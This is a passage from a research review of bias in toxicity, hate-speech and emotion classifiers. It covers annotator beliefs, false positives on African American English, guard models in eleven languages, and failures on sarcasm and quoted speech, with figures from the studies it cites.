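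Readers also tend to overestimate moral outrage, an emotion that matters a great deal to monitors. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) describe a field survey that compared Twitter users' own reports of outrage, collected in real time, with observers' judgements. Observers inferred more intense outrage than the users reported, and the effect was stronger in observers who spent more time on social media learning about politics. An organisation that recruits politically engaged annotators because they understand the subject may therefore get labels that exaggerate the anger.

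### How annotators' beliefs change the labels

Toxicity labels also vary with the labeller's opinions. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and then to answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people ("Where is white history month?"), five were in African American English (a rule-governed variety of English spoken in many Black American communities), and five simply contained swearing.

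The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so the belief score accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. Conservative politics (−0.44) and support for unrestricted offensive speech (−0.47) also correlated with lower racism ratings. People with traditional values found the swearing more offensive, but that correlation was weaker (0.25).

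Beliefs had much less effect on the ratings of posts in African American English. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating those posts as racist was only 0.09. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist, while annotators' race made no significant difference. Sap and colleagues also ran a pilot check of Perspective API. Its scores for anti-Black posts followed the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs somewhat more closely than those of other annotators (correlations of 0.29 and 0.17), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

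A reader's politics can even reverse the label they choose. In the 2023 paper *Hashtags as signals of political identity*, people on the left rated tweets tagged #AllLivesMatter as more racist and offensive than tweets tagged #BlackLivesMatter, and people on the right did the opposite. Political orientation predicted the ratings better than any other demographic trait in the study.

Later work supports the general finding but makes it harder to say whose labels will differ. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four collections of offensive and hateful posts. After their statistical model accounted for differences in how strict annotators were and how bad the posts were, general traits such as age, gender and politics mostly had no reliable effect by themselves. One exception was how much an annotator valued protecting people from harm.

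Combinations of traits mattered more. In one collection, older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. In another, women appeared to give higher toxicity ratings to posts with slurs related to prostitution. In a third, the most consistent predictors were whether the annotator minded seeing the post and wanted it removed, but these questions are close to the rating question itself. When Maurer and colleagues split one collection's 4,309 annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

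Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos reanalysed Sap and colleagues' data, along with three other collections, looking for posts whose ratings split into opposing camps. Gender accounted for part of the split in Sap and colleagues' data, and ethnicity did so in the other three collections. On some posts, no possible grouping of the annotators explained the disagreement. They estimate that reliably attributing disagreement to annotators' traits takes up to 20 annotators per post, but many collections have three to five. These results seriously qualify Sap and colleagues' findings, but they are not a failed replication, because the traits available in the four collections did not include a scale of racist beliefs, the strongest predictor in the earlier study.

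In two other recent studies, the effect of annotators' identity depended on the question they were asked or the group the content was about. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), annotators' party affiliation influenced how they classified the subject of a comment about COVID-19 vaccination. It had no detectable effect on whether they thought the comment expressed regret, although their agreement about regret was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did. A developer therefore can't fix the labels with a single correction for outsiders being too strict or too lenient.

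### When the reader's reaction is what counts

Defenders of reader labels can answer that moderation exists to protect readers, so the author's feelings are irrelevant. Some annotation projects explicitly ask about readers. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), annotators marked the emotions a text might evoke in a general reader, so the author's own feelings could not prove a label wrong. Li and colleagues themselves accept outside annotation as appropriate for toxicity and hate speech.

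To remove abuse, a platform can go by how readers react to a message rather than what its author felt. If a teenager sends a classmate the message "nobody would miss you" as a joke, the classmate may still be hurt, and the platform has good reason to hide the message without finding out what the sender felt. Perspective also defines toxicity by readers' reactions, so readers are the right people to ask whether a comment is toxic.

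The reply still leaves open which readers to ask. If a platform averages labels from all annotators, those who see nothing wrong with an anti-Black post will lower its score, and the average will understate how harmful Black readers find it. Sap and colleagues ask whose perspective should count and urge developers to consult everyone the system will affect. Many platform rules also depend on the author's intent, which reader labels can't fully establish.

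The reply fails once someone uses the label to judge the author. If a school's software flags the same message as evidence that the sender is angry or dangerous, the label shows only how a stranger might take the words. In Li and colleagues' study, the majority vote of the readers who differed from the author matched none of the author's labels on at least half of the posts. Intent is even harder to infer, because none of these studies asked authors what they planned to do. A better classifier trained on strangers' labels would only predict the strangers' guesses more accurately.

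Measuring the mood of a whole population falls between these uses. Reader labels can show how hostile a forum seems to visitors. They can measure how angry its members are only if readers' errors cancel out, and Brady's results suggest that, for outrage, the errors add up instead.

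## Error rates by dialect and language

Annotators are more likely to misread posts written in a dialect they don't know. Most research on this problem concerns African American English. In this dialect, "She a nurse" is a complete sentence, "I be out every Friday" describes a habit, and a mock insult can be a sign of affection. A reader who doesn't know these conventions may mistake the grammar for carelessness and the joke for hostility, and a classifier trained on that reader's labels will reproduce those errors.

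### The findings of 2019

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from geotagged tweets and census data. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more often crowdworkers labelled it "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

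Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on African American English with those on white-aligned English, meaning language typical of mostly white areas.

| Label | False positive rate, African American English | False positive rate, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

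These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so they may understate the gap. The second classifier also made the opposite error, classifying as normal 30.5% of the tweets in white-aligned English that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

On millions of other tweets, the classifiers labelled African American English offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned English. The ratio was smaller for tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the first collection labelled tweets by African American authors offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. A smaller ratio would be expected if the classifier reacts to dialect, because many African Americans don't use the dialect in every tweet, or at all. Perspective API had a similar problem. It gave "I saw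 him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, a score of 95%.

An experiment with 1,351 tweets tested whether knowing more about the writer would change annotators' labels. One group of crowdworkers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers in the first group said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. So part of the bias came from missing information, which a platform could give annotators. However, three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues caution that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

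For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets from users whose language the Blodgett model strongly associated with either black or white Americans. In nearly every comparison, the classifiers applied negative labels more often to the black-aligned tweets. One classifier labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets. The only significant exception was a "racism" label, which its classifier had learned mostly from anti-Muslim tweets and rarely applied to either group.

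Expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, labelled one of the five collections, but the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

### Different words or different treatment

Davidson and colleagues measured how often classifiers applied labels, but nobody had checked whether the labels were correct. An accurate classifier would also have produced a gap if one set of tweets contained more abuse than the other. They partly tested this by comparing only tweets that shared a keyword. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which speakers of the dialect mostly use innocuously, appeared 15 times as often in the black-aligned tweets. Among tweets that contained it, one classifier labelled 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech, reversing the original gap. Most other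 gaps shrank but did not disappear. Among tweets containing "bitch", another classifier labelled black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones.

Vocabulary therefore accounts for part of the difference. Penalising a word that is harmless in a dialect is still one way to misread the dialect, but the effect of vocabulary means that a raw gap can depend heavily on which posts go into the test. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found something similar for groups mentioned in a text. One LLM's excess of false positives on statements about Black people shrank considerably when the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group they named.

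Later tests of other software have mostly found a gap in the same direction, with the same uncertainty about content. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested Perspective and four kinds of open software on tweets, YouTube text and interviews. Most of these tools were biased against African American English in most settings, and speakers who used many of its expressions received much higher toxicity scores than other speakers discussing nearly the same subject.

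Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a popular fine-tuned encoder, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard English. The average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher for African American English, but low for both (0.046 and 0.005). Median toxicity scores were far below any normal threshold, at about 0.05 for African American English and close to zero for standard English, so the extra flags would come from the minority of tweets with high scores. Ghimire found more flags on African American English at every threshold between the extremes and called them false positives. That assumes all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which is unlikely.

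Comparing two versions of the same message is a better way to hold content constant. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had translated into standard English. Three LLMs rated each version from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including aggression, rudeness and intelligence. Every model gave the dialect versions higher average scores for the negative traits and lower ones for the positive traits. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but most were small to moderate. The largest were in ratings of how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated a tweet seemed.

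The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions at once. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect increased by about half. This matters for moderation because a system that ranks posts for review has to compare them. Telling the models which dialect they were reading made two of the three more biased in side-by-side comparisons, which differs from the effect it had on Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers.

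These results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to content, although a translator may sometimes have softened a tweet while standardising it. However, the results concern ratings of character, and a slightly higher rudeness score might never change a decision about a post.

### Anger in Los Angeles tweets

All of these studies except Resende's used tweets from the Blodgett collection or its estimates of dialect, so they are less independent than they look. Dorn and colleagues used other tweets, measured dialect differently and, most importantly, asked speakers of African American English what emotions the tweets expressed. They started with 5.8 million geotagged tweets from Los Angeles County from between September 2010 and November 2014, and had 2.7 million after removing very short tweets and those with links.

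They gave every tweet a dialect-density score. Software looked for 15 features of the dialect, such as a missing "is" ("She a nurse"), "done" for a completed action ("she done left already") and local slang. It scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 across the collection and took the average:

Dialect density = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*₁₅) / 15

Tweets scoring 0.07 or more counted as dialect-heavy. A tweet that fully showed one feature and none of the others would score 0.067, just below the cut-off. The score seems to measure something real, because it correlated strongly (0.68) with the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood where the author posted the tweet.

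The researchers sampled 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy. Three African American annotators fluent in the dialect labelled the dialect-heavy tweets, and their labels were the standard for judging the software. A mixed group, including nine people who didn't speak the dialect, labelled the rest, which represented general American English. The table shows how many times higher the four best systems' error rates were on the dialect-heavy tweets. RobertaGo is an encoder trained on GoEmotions. Latimer is a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on folk tales, community oral histories and grassroots publications.

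| System | False anger | False disgust | Missed joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | not higher | 1.8 |
| RobertaGo | 2.3 | 2.5 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

SpanEmo had the largest gap in percentage points. Among tweets that contained no anger, it labeled 25% of those in general American English and 60% of the dialect-heavy ones as angry. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer of these errors, with an overall false positive rate of 12%, but the ratio between its dialect and general American English rates was higher. The study's figures imply rates of roughly 20% on the dialect and 7% on general American English. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in the dialect, although it missed only 9% of joyful tweets overall.

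These differences disappear when results are averaged across all the emotions. GPT-4o-mini's average precision was 0.57 on dialect-heavy tweets and 0.55 on the whole sample, and its recall was also almost the same on both, so a buyer who asked only for average accuracy by dialect would have seen no problem.

Latimer's ratio for false anger fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.6, and in a sample of this size a handful of tweets could account for the difference. It did better on disgust, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini's (F1 of 0.56 versus 0.59). The result is encouraging for training on a wider range of writing, but it is weak evidence that such training would fix the problem.

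### Swearing and neighbourhoods

Two of the 15 dialect features involve swearing: the n-word in a neutral or friendly sense, and "ass" as a kind of pronoun or intensifier, as in "I divorced his ass" or "some random-ass bar". Dorn and colleagues used regressions to estimate how strongly each feature influenced the labels. The n-word had an average effect of 0.29 on the labels of annotators from outside the community, 0.20 on the systems' labels and 0.17 on the ingroup annotators' labels. For "ass", the effects were 0.21, 0.24 and 0.17. Both words therefore affected the systems' labels more than those of people who use the dialect. For joy, anger and disgust, the systems also agreed more closely with outsiders than with ingroup annotators.

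In the regressions, however, dialect features explained only 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels and 17% in GPT-4o-mini's, so most of the variation came from something else in the text.

The researchers also ran the cheaper systems on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results by neighbourhood. Predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27) and fell with the share of white residents (−0.51). Predicted joy showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.10 for the African American share and 0.27 for the white share. Using such a system to map hostility in Los Angeles would therefore tend to direct attention to Black neighbourhoods.

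A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation between neighbourhoods. Because annotators didn't label the tweets in this part of the study, the correlation can't show how much of the pattern came from mistakes and how much from real differences in what people posted. The error rates in the labelled sample suggest that mistakes contributed, which is enough to make such a map unreliable.

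### How far to trust the Los Angeles figures

The biggest weakness is the labelling. Three people can't represent every speaker of the dialect, which is why Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver". One annotator alone labelled 24% of the dialect-heavy tweets, and two labelled the rest. The tweets that weren't dialect-heavy had 3.4 annotators on average. Four of the twelve annotators also co-wrote the paper. The ingroup annotators agreed well about anger (a kappa of 0.71), so relying on one person is less worrying for anger than for joy (0.50).

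The comparison is harder to interpret because different panels labelled the two sets of tweets. Ingroup annotators generally reported more emotion than outsiders, whatever the dialect. If that made them more likely to mark anger, the dialect-heavy tweets would have fewer false positives, and the study would understate the gap. But a rule that counted an emotion as present if even one annotator saw it strongly would produce fewer false positives for tweets with more annotators, which could exaggerate the gap. Separating these effects would require the same people to label both sets.

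SpanEmo's results imply that annotators found anger in nearly half of the dialect-heavy tweets but only about a tenth of those in general American English. Its false positive rate was 25% for general American English, 60% for dialect-heavy tweets and 37% overall, so about two-thirds of the tweets without anger must have been in general American English. Combining that share with SpanEmo's precision (0.49) and recall (0.91) for anger gives the estimates above. The difference may not reflect how angry speakers of the dialect are. Swearing raises the dialect score, so the selection may have favoured heated tweets.

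As Chouldechova's proof suggests, the choice of measure matters a great deal. If SpanEmo's recall was about the same in both sets, its "anger" label was right nearly 60% of the time on dialect-heavy tweets and about 30% of the time on the others. A vendor could use those figures to argue that the tool works better on African American English, but a tweet in the dialect with no anger in it would still have had a 60% chance of getting the label.

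Other objections affect the size of the gap more than its direction. A threshold above 0.05 for SpanEmo and RobertaGo would probably have produced fewer false positives in both sets, but GPT-4o-mini, which did not use that threshold, had a higher ratio than SpanEmo. Chance is also unlikely to explain a difference of 35 percentage points across several hundred tweets.

The age of the material is a more serious limit. The tweets are at least twelve years old, slang has changed since, and developers have replaced every LLM in the study. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026, which may well have narrowed the gap, since better models make fewer mistakes of most kinds. There is some evidence that fairly recent small models still react to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that wording an instruction in African American English made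 Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 much less likely to refuse it. But that result is only weak evidence of how often today's best models mistake the dialect for anger, so anyone who plans to use one for monitoring would have to measure it.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Speakers of other languages face a different mix of errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on English and ten other languages, using cases that native speakers had written or checked. Some cases were harmless but looked like hate, such as "That's a great fucking idea" or a sentence that quotes an insult to object to it. Others were hateful but contained no slur, swear word or open insult.

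The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are LLMs trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table covers four of the five systems. It gives the share of harmless cases each one flagged, then the share of hateful cases it missed.

| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
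| Portuguese | 29% / 75% | 58% / 25% | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The Hindi row shows why both numbers are necessary. The word list contains Hindi only in the Devanagari script, so it couldn't recognise anything in these cases. It therefore flagged no harmless Hindi, which would look like perfect fairness in a report that covered only false positives.

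Because thresholds affect both numbers, Sabadin and colleagues also measured each system's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random hateful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They compared each AUC with the accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators, averaged over hateful and harmless cases. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the annotators, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators called 55% of the harmless cases hateful.

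Bigger models helped some languages much more than others. Across nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest guard model to 0.81 for each of the two larger ones. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 on the same Arabic cases and 0.92 on the same Hindi cases, so it was possible to tell the cases apart.

Some differences between languages arise by chance. If a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, and researchers tested 100 cases in each, the best and worst results would typically differ by about 9 points. Sabadin and colleagues therefore calculated how large a gap to expect if a system performed equally well in every language. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in flagged harmless cases was 11.2 points, about what chance would produce. The gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with an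 expected 23.5. There is therefore good evidence that this model misses more hate in some languages than in others, but no good evidence that it wrongly flags harmless cases more often in some languages.

The researchers deliberately chose cases that are hard to tell apart, so the percentages in the table do not estimate error rates on ordinary posts. In addition, developers designed the guard models for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, which may treat a quoted insult as unsafe regardless of why it is quoted.

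### Whether both errors have one cause

Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongly flagging harmless posts and missing harmful ones come from the same mistake. A system that recognises harm by vocabulary will flag anything that resembles abuse, including dialect, friendly swearing and reclaimed slurs, and will miss harm expressed in ordinary words. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a 13-year-old or from an older sibling planning a surprise. Only the people involved and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two.

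If they are right, adjusting the threshold only exchanges one error for the other, and developers should train systems to recognise what a message does, such as demanding secrecy or money. The word list provides their strongest supporting evidence. The languages in which it flagged the most harmless cases were generally those in which it missed the least hate, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two rankings. The toxicity classifier had a similar pattern (−0.73). Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag a typical harmless case in Portuguese but not in French.

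The guard models' results fit the theory less well. PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi, so its extra false alarms didn't come with fewer misses. Either reliance on vocabulary or a poor understanding of Arabic could explain this, and the test can't distinguish the two. Sabadin and colleagues haven't shown that a system built to recognise behaviour would do better, because suitable test cases for grooming, coercion and scams don't yet exist. They also have a commercial interest in the answer, since Sabadin runs Tuteliq, which develops such systems, Harding is its chief scientific officer and Kingston advises it. However, they tested none of Tuteliq's products and released their code and results for others to check.

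African American English is a useful test of the theory because developers have more training data for English than for any other language, yet its dialects still cause errors. Sap and colleagues' second classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English far more often than harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but it missed less of the abuse in African American English. That looks like a trade-off for the people writing the tweets. It may be worse for Black users as targets of abuse, because the classifier missed much more abuse in white-aligned English, where Davidson and colleagues would expect more of the racist abuse against them. Lowering the threshold would catch more of that abuse but also flag even more harmless tweets in African American English.

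## Tests on sarcasm, irony and quoted speech

Sarcastic writers rely on readers to notice that they don't mean what they literally write. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) collects examples from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site where users post short entries under a shared title. Under "The invasion of Caddebostan Beach by Syrians", one user called the Syrians "our brothers" and asked whether people tired of war shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. The wording is kind, but the entry mocks the refugees. Under "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", another user answered that minibus and taxi drivers do. That entry makes fun of the conspiracy theory, and the annotators labelled it harmless.

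A classifier that relies on wording could get both wrong. The first entry is easy to miss because it has friendly words and no insult. The second is easy to flag by mistake because it answers a question about Jews ruling the world, and antisemitic posts often contain similar wording. An emotion classifier can make both kinds of error on one sentence. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Of course! I love being yelled at in meetings!" Someone who took it literally would label it as joy and miss the anger.

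### Sarcastic hate in Turkish

The SarcasTraps test set has 479 entries from discussions about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, or immigrants and refugees. Three native speakers, including both researchers, labelled each entry for hate and for sarcasm. For sarcastic entries, they judged whether the writer's intended meaning was hostile to a group. The non-sarcastic entries comprised 154 hateful and 124 harmless ones, and the sarcastic entries 94 hateful and 107 harmless.

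Metin and Keküllüoğlu tested six hate-speech classifiers on these entries. Four came from fine-tuning two encoders, BERTurk (a Turkish version of BERT) and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, separately on two Turkish collections, one by Mayda and colleagues and one called SU-HS. The other two were the LLMs GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which got a definition of hate speech but no examples. All six received the title along with the entry.

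The four encoders had a recall of 0.66 to 0.82 on plain hate, but only 0.29 to 0.40 on sarcastic hate. All four missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries. Mock praise and veiled threats were recurring problems. GPT-4.1 still had a recall of 0.82 on sarcastic hate, but its precision fell from 0.83 to 0.57.

GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 55% of harmless sarcastic entries as hate, compared with 26% of harmless entries in plain language. The published results don't include these false positive rates, so they are calculated here from the recall, the precision and the number of entries. GPT-4.1's recall on sarcastic hate was 0.819, so it found 77 of the 94 hateful entries. Its precision was 56.6%, so it flagged 136 sarcastic entries in all, including 59 of the 107 harmless ones. For plain language, the same steps give 184 flags, of which 152 were correct and 32 were among the 124 harmless entries.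 The sarcasm counts also mean that GPT-4.1 classified 125 of the 201 sarcastic entries correctly, which matches its published accuracy of 62.2%.

The table gives the results for all six systems. The encoders' figures are averages over five training runs.

| System | Recall, plain hate | Recall, sarcastic hate | False positive rate, plain | False positive rate, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk (SU-HS) | 79% | 37% | 15% | 14% |
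| BERTurk (Mayda) | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (SU-HS) | 68% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (Mayda) | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

Precision alone is misleading for some of the encoders. When BERTurk was trained on SU-HS, its precision fell from 0.87 on plain entries to 0.69 on sarcastic ones, but its false positive rate hardly changed. Precision fell because the model found much less of the hate in sarcastic entries, so false alarms made up a larger share of its flags.

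With sarcasm, the encoders mostly missed hate and the LLMs mostly raised false alarms, but all six systems became much worse at telling hateful entries from harmless ones. When the entries were plainly worded, the systems flagged hateful ones 51 to 73 percentage points more often than harmless ones. When the entries were sarcastic, the difference was only 5 to 27 points. Adjusting the LLMs to flag less or the encoders to flag more would therefore probably exchange one kind of error for the other.

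At least one of the two LLMs wrongly flagged 77 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries, and both flagged 46. Many of the wrongly flagged entries were sarcastic political comments and criticism. A government that used such a system to look for hate could end up collecting jokes about its own policies. Some of the disagreement between the LLMs and the annotators may come from their different definitions of hate. The LLMs' prompt covered attacks on "a person or group" over identity, while the annotators did not count hostility towards a specific individual as hate.

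The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 26% to 55%. The bigger problem is that Metin and Keküllüoğlu sought out titles likely to attract hostility and sometimes kept only the relevant part of a longer entry, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary posts. GPT-4.1's precision on sarcastic entries would drop from 57% to about 1.5% if only 1% of them, rather than nearly half, were hateful. Both LLMs predate mid-2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

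### Other people's anger

People also report other people's words and feelings. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales, 2026) examines 12,747 posts from r/QAnonCasualties, a Reddit support group for people whose relatives or friends believe in QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory. A typical post describes a furious parent or spouse, though the writer may be more sad than angry.

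The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label posts for four emotions in the writer: anger, fear, sadness and disgust. They instructed it to ignore other people's emotions and not to infer an emotion from the topic alone. To check the labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 posts for all four emotions. Depending on the emotion, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched one researcher's on 79% to 98% of posts and the other's on 73% to 90%. The NRC word list and an encoder trained on GoEmotions did far worse, and their agreement with the two researchers was close to chance (average kappas of about 0.05 or less).

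In 27 of the 400 judgements, the two annotators agreed and GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer. Its answer differed from one annotator's 43 times in total and from the other's 73 times. Both counts include the 27, so the annotators must have disagreed with each other on 62 judgements and agreed on 338. GPT-4o-mini was therefore wrong in about 8% of the judgements on which the annotators agreed. Doan and colleagues sorted the 27 errors into four types.

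| Source of the error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted person's emotion | 9 | The writer quoted a father's angry reply. The LLM labelled the writer with disgust, but the writer was sad. |
| Words from the topic | 8 | A mother had threatened relatives over politics. The LLM labelled the writer with fear, but the tone was one of weary contempt. |
| Sarcasm, idioms and rhetorical questions | 6 | The post ended with a sarcastic line. The LLM labelled it anger, although the writer had named the emotion as sadness a few lines earlier. |
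| Emotion without emotional words | 4 | A healthcare worker described intubating COVID patients and trying to protect a baby from unvaccinated relatives. The LLM missed the fear. |

Twenty-four of the 27 were false positives. Anger was the least reliable label. The first annotator found no anger from the writer in 51 of the 100 posts, but GPT-4o-mini labelled 21 of those angry, a false positive rate of 41%. By the second annotator's judgement, the rate was 47% (24 of 51). GPT-4o-mini's accuracy for anger was still 79% because it also found every post that the first annotator considered angry.

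The nine errors over quoted emotion occurred even though the researchers had revised their prompts several times and the prompt explicitly warned against such errors. These errors could also distort the study's conclusions. Doan and colleagues found that writers were somewhat more likely to express anger when a relative's beliefs seemed rooted in politics or religion than when they seemed to result from a health crisis, the pandemic or social media. If the more hostile relatives are also quoted more often, some of that difference may reflect the relatives' anger rather than the writers'. A hate-speech classifier can make a similar mistake with counter-speech by attributing a quoted slur to the person objecting to it.

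### Newer models and obvious sarcasm

LLMs have become very good at recognising sarcasm when the clues are in the text. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 low-cost models on 1,000 invented posts about academic research. Half were sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had failed to recognise as sarcasm. One sarcastic post in the test is gushing praise for the robustness of a finding that holds "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". GPT-5 Mini recognised 99% of the posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all of them. Either model could label 50,000 posts for about five dollars. Haman ran the tests in September 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 should do at least as well.

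Results varied widely between models, however. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4% of the difficult sarcastic posts. The other half of the test had equal numbers of five kinds of post. There, the 59 models recognised an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with 93% to 96% of each other kind. When models misread either of two sarcastic examples that Haman printed, they usually took it for genuine praise. An agency that runs a small model on its own machines to keep data private may therefore get much worse results than these headline scores.

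Haman's test was also easier than real monitoring in some ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those that both models and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled the same way. This removed the ambiguous cases and means the scores measure agreement with other LLMs, although Haman checked every label by hand. The models also had to sort each post into only one of the five kinds, such as sarcastic criticism or genuine praise. A hate-speech classifier must also work out whom the sarcasm is aimed at. Someone who recognises the taxi-driver entry as a joke still has to see that its target is the conspiracy theory and not Jews.

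Models can also label sincere text as ironic. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both current in January 2025, on 1,000 English tweets. With a simple prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled almost everything ironic and correctly recognised only 6% of the tweets that weren't. Asking it to reason step by step raised that to 38%. The same instruction slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores, but the drop was not statistically significant. One basketball fan wrote that it was "kind of amazing" that Denver got two players in exchange for one. GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled the tweet sincere with the simple prompt, but its step-by-step reasoning led it to label the tweet ironic.

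A model that detects sarcasm where there is none poses a different risk to monitors from one that takes everything literally. It might mistake sincere praise of a minority for mockery, or a real threat for a joke.

Recognising sarcasm doesn't reveal the feeling behind it either. Gao and colleagues took 690 lines of television dialogue and divided the sarcastic ones into seven types, including self-deprecating, polite and raging. The best of five LLMs, a version of Gemini 2.5, had an average F1 of only 0.37 at naming the type, compared with 0.67 for a trained person. The researchers also asked the models to identify the emotion in a line before deciding whether it was sarcastic. This helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet with most types of sarcasm, but it recognised only 66% of sincere lines, down from 91% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When a character teased a friend with "Like you, you big liar!",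 every model labelled the line obnoxious sarcasm, and the emotion prompt produced the label "disgust". These models are now old, but the result is a reason to test any system that uses emotion labels as clues to hostility.

### What the rest of the conversation adds

People often recognise sarcasm from what came before it or from knowing the writer. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a research survey, notes that studies of Reddit have long stressed the importance of the conversation and the user's history. It concludes that larger models won't necessarily understand sarcasm that depends on culture or context. *The Register Gap* (2026) gives an example from Nigeria, where switching from Standard English to Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. Benchmarks built from English-only posts don't test for this, and a classifier that treats Pidgin as bad English would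 miss it.

Extra information seems to help, though the measured gains are modest. *The Register Gap* cites earlier work in which giving LLMs retrieved background information improved their average F1 on sarcasm by up to 9.87%. Metin and Keküllüoğlu cite evidence that titles can help software detect sarcasm on Ekşi Sözlük. However, they gave the titles to every system in their own test, so their results can't show how much the titles helped with detecting hate. The systems still made many errors with the titles.

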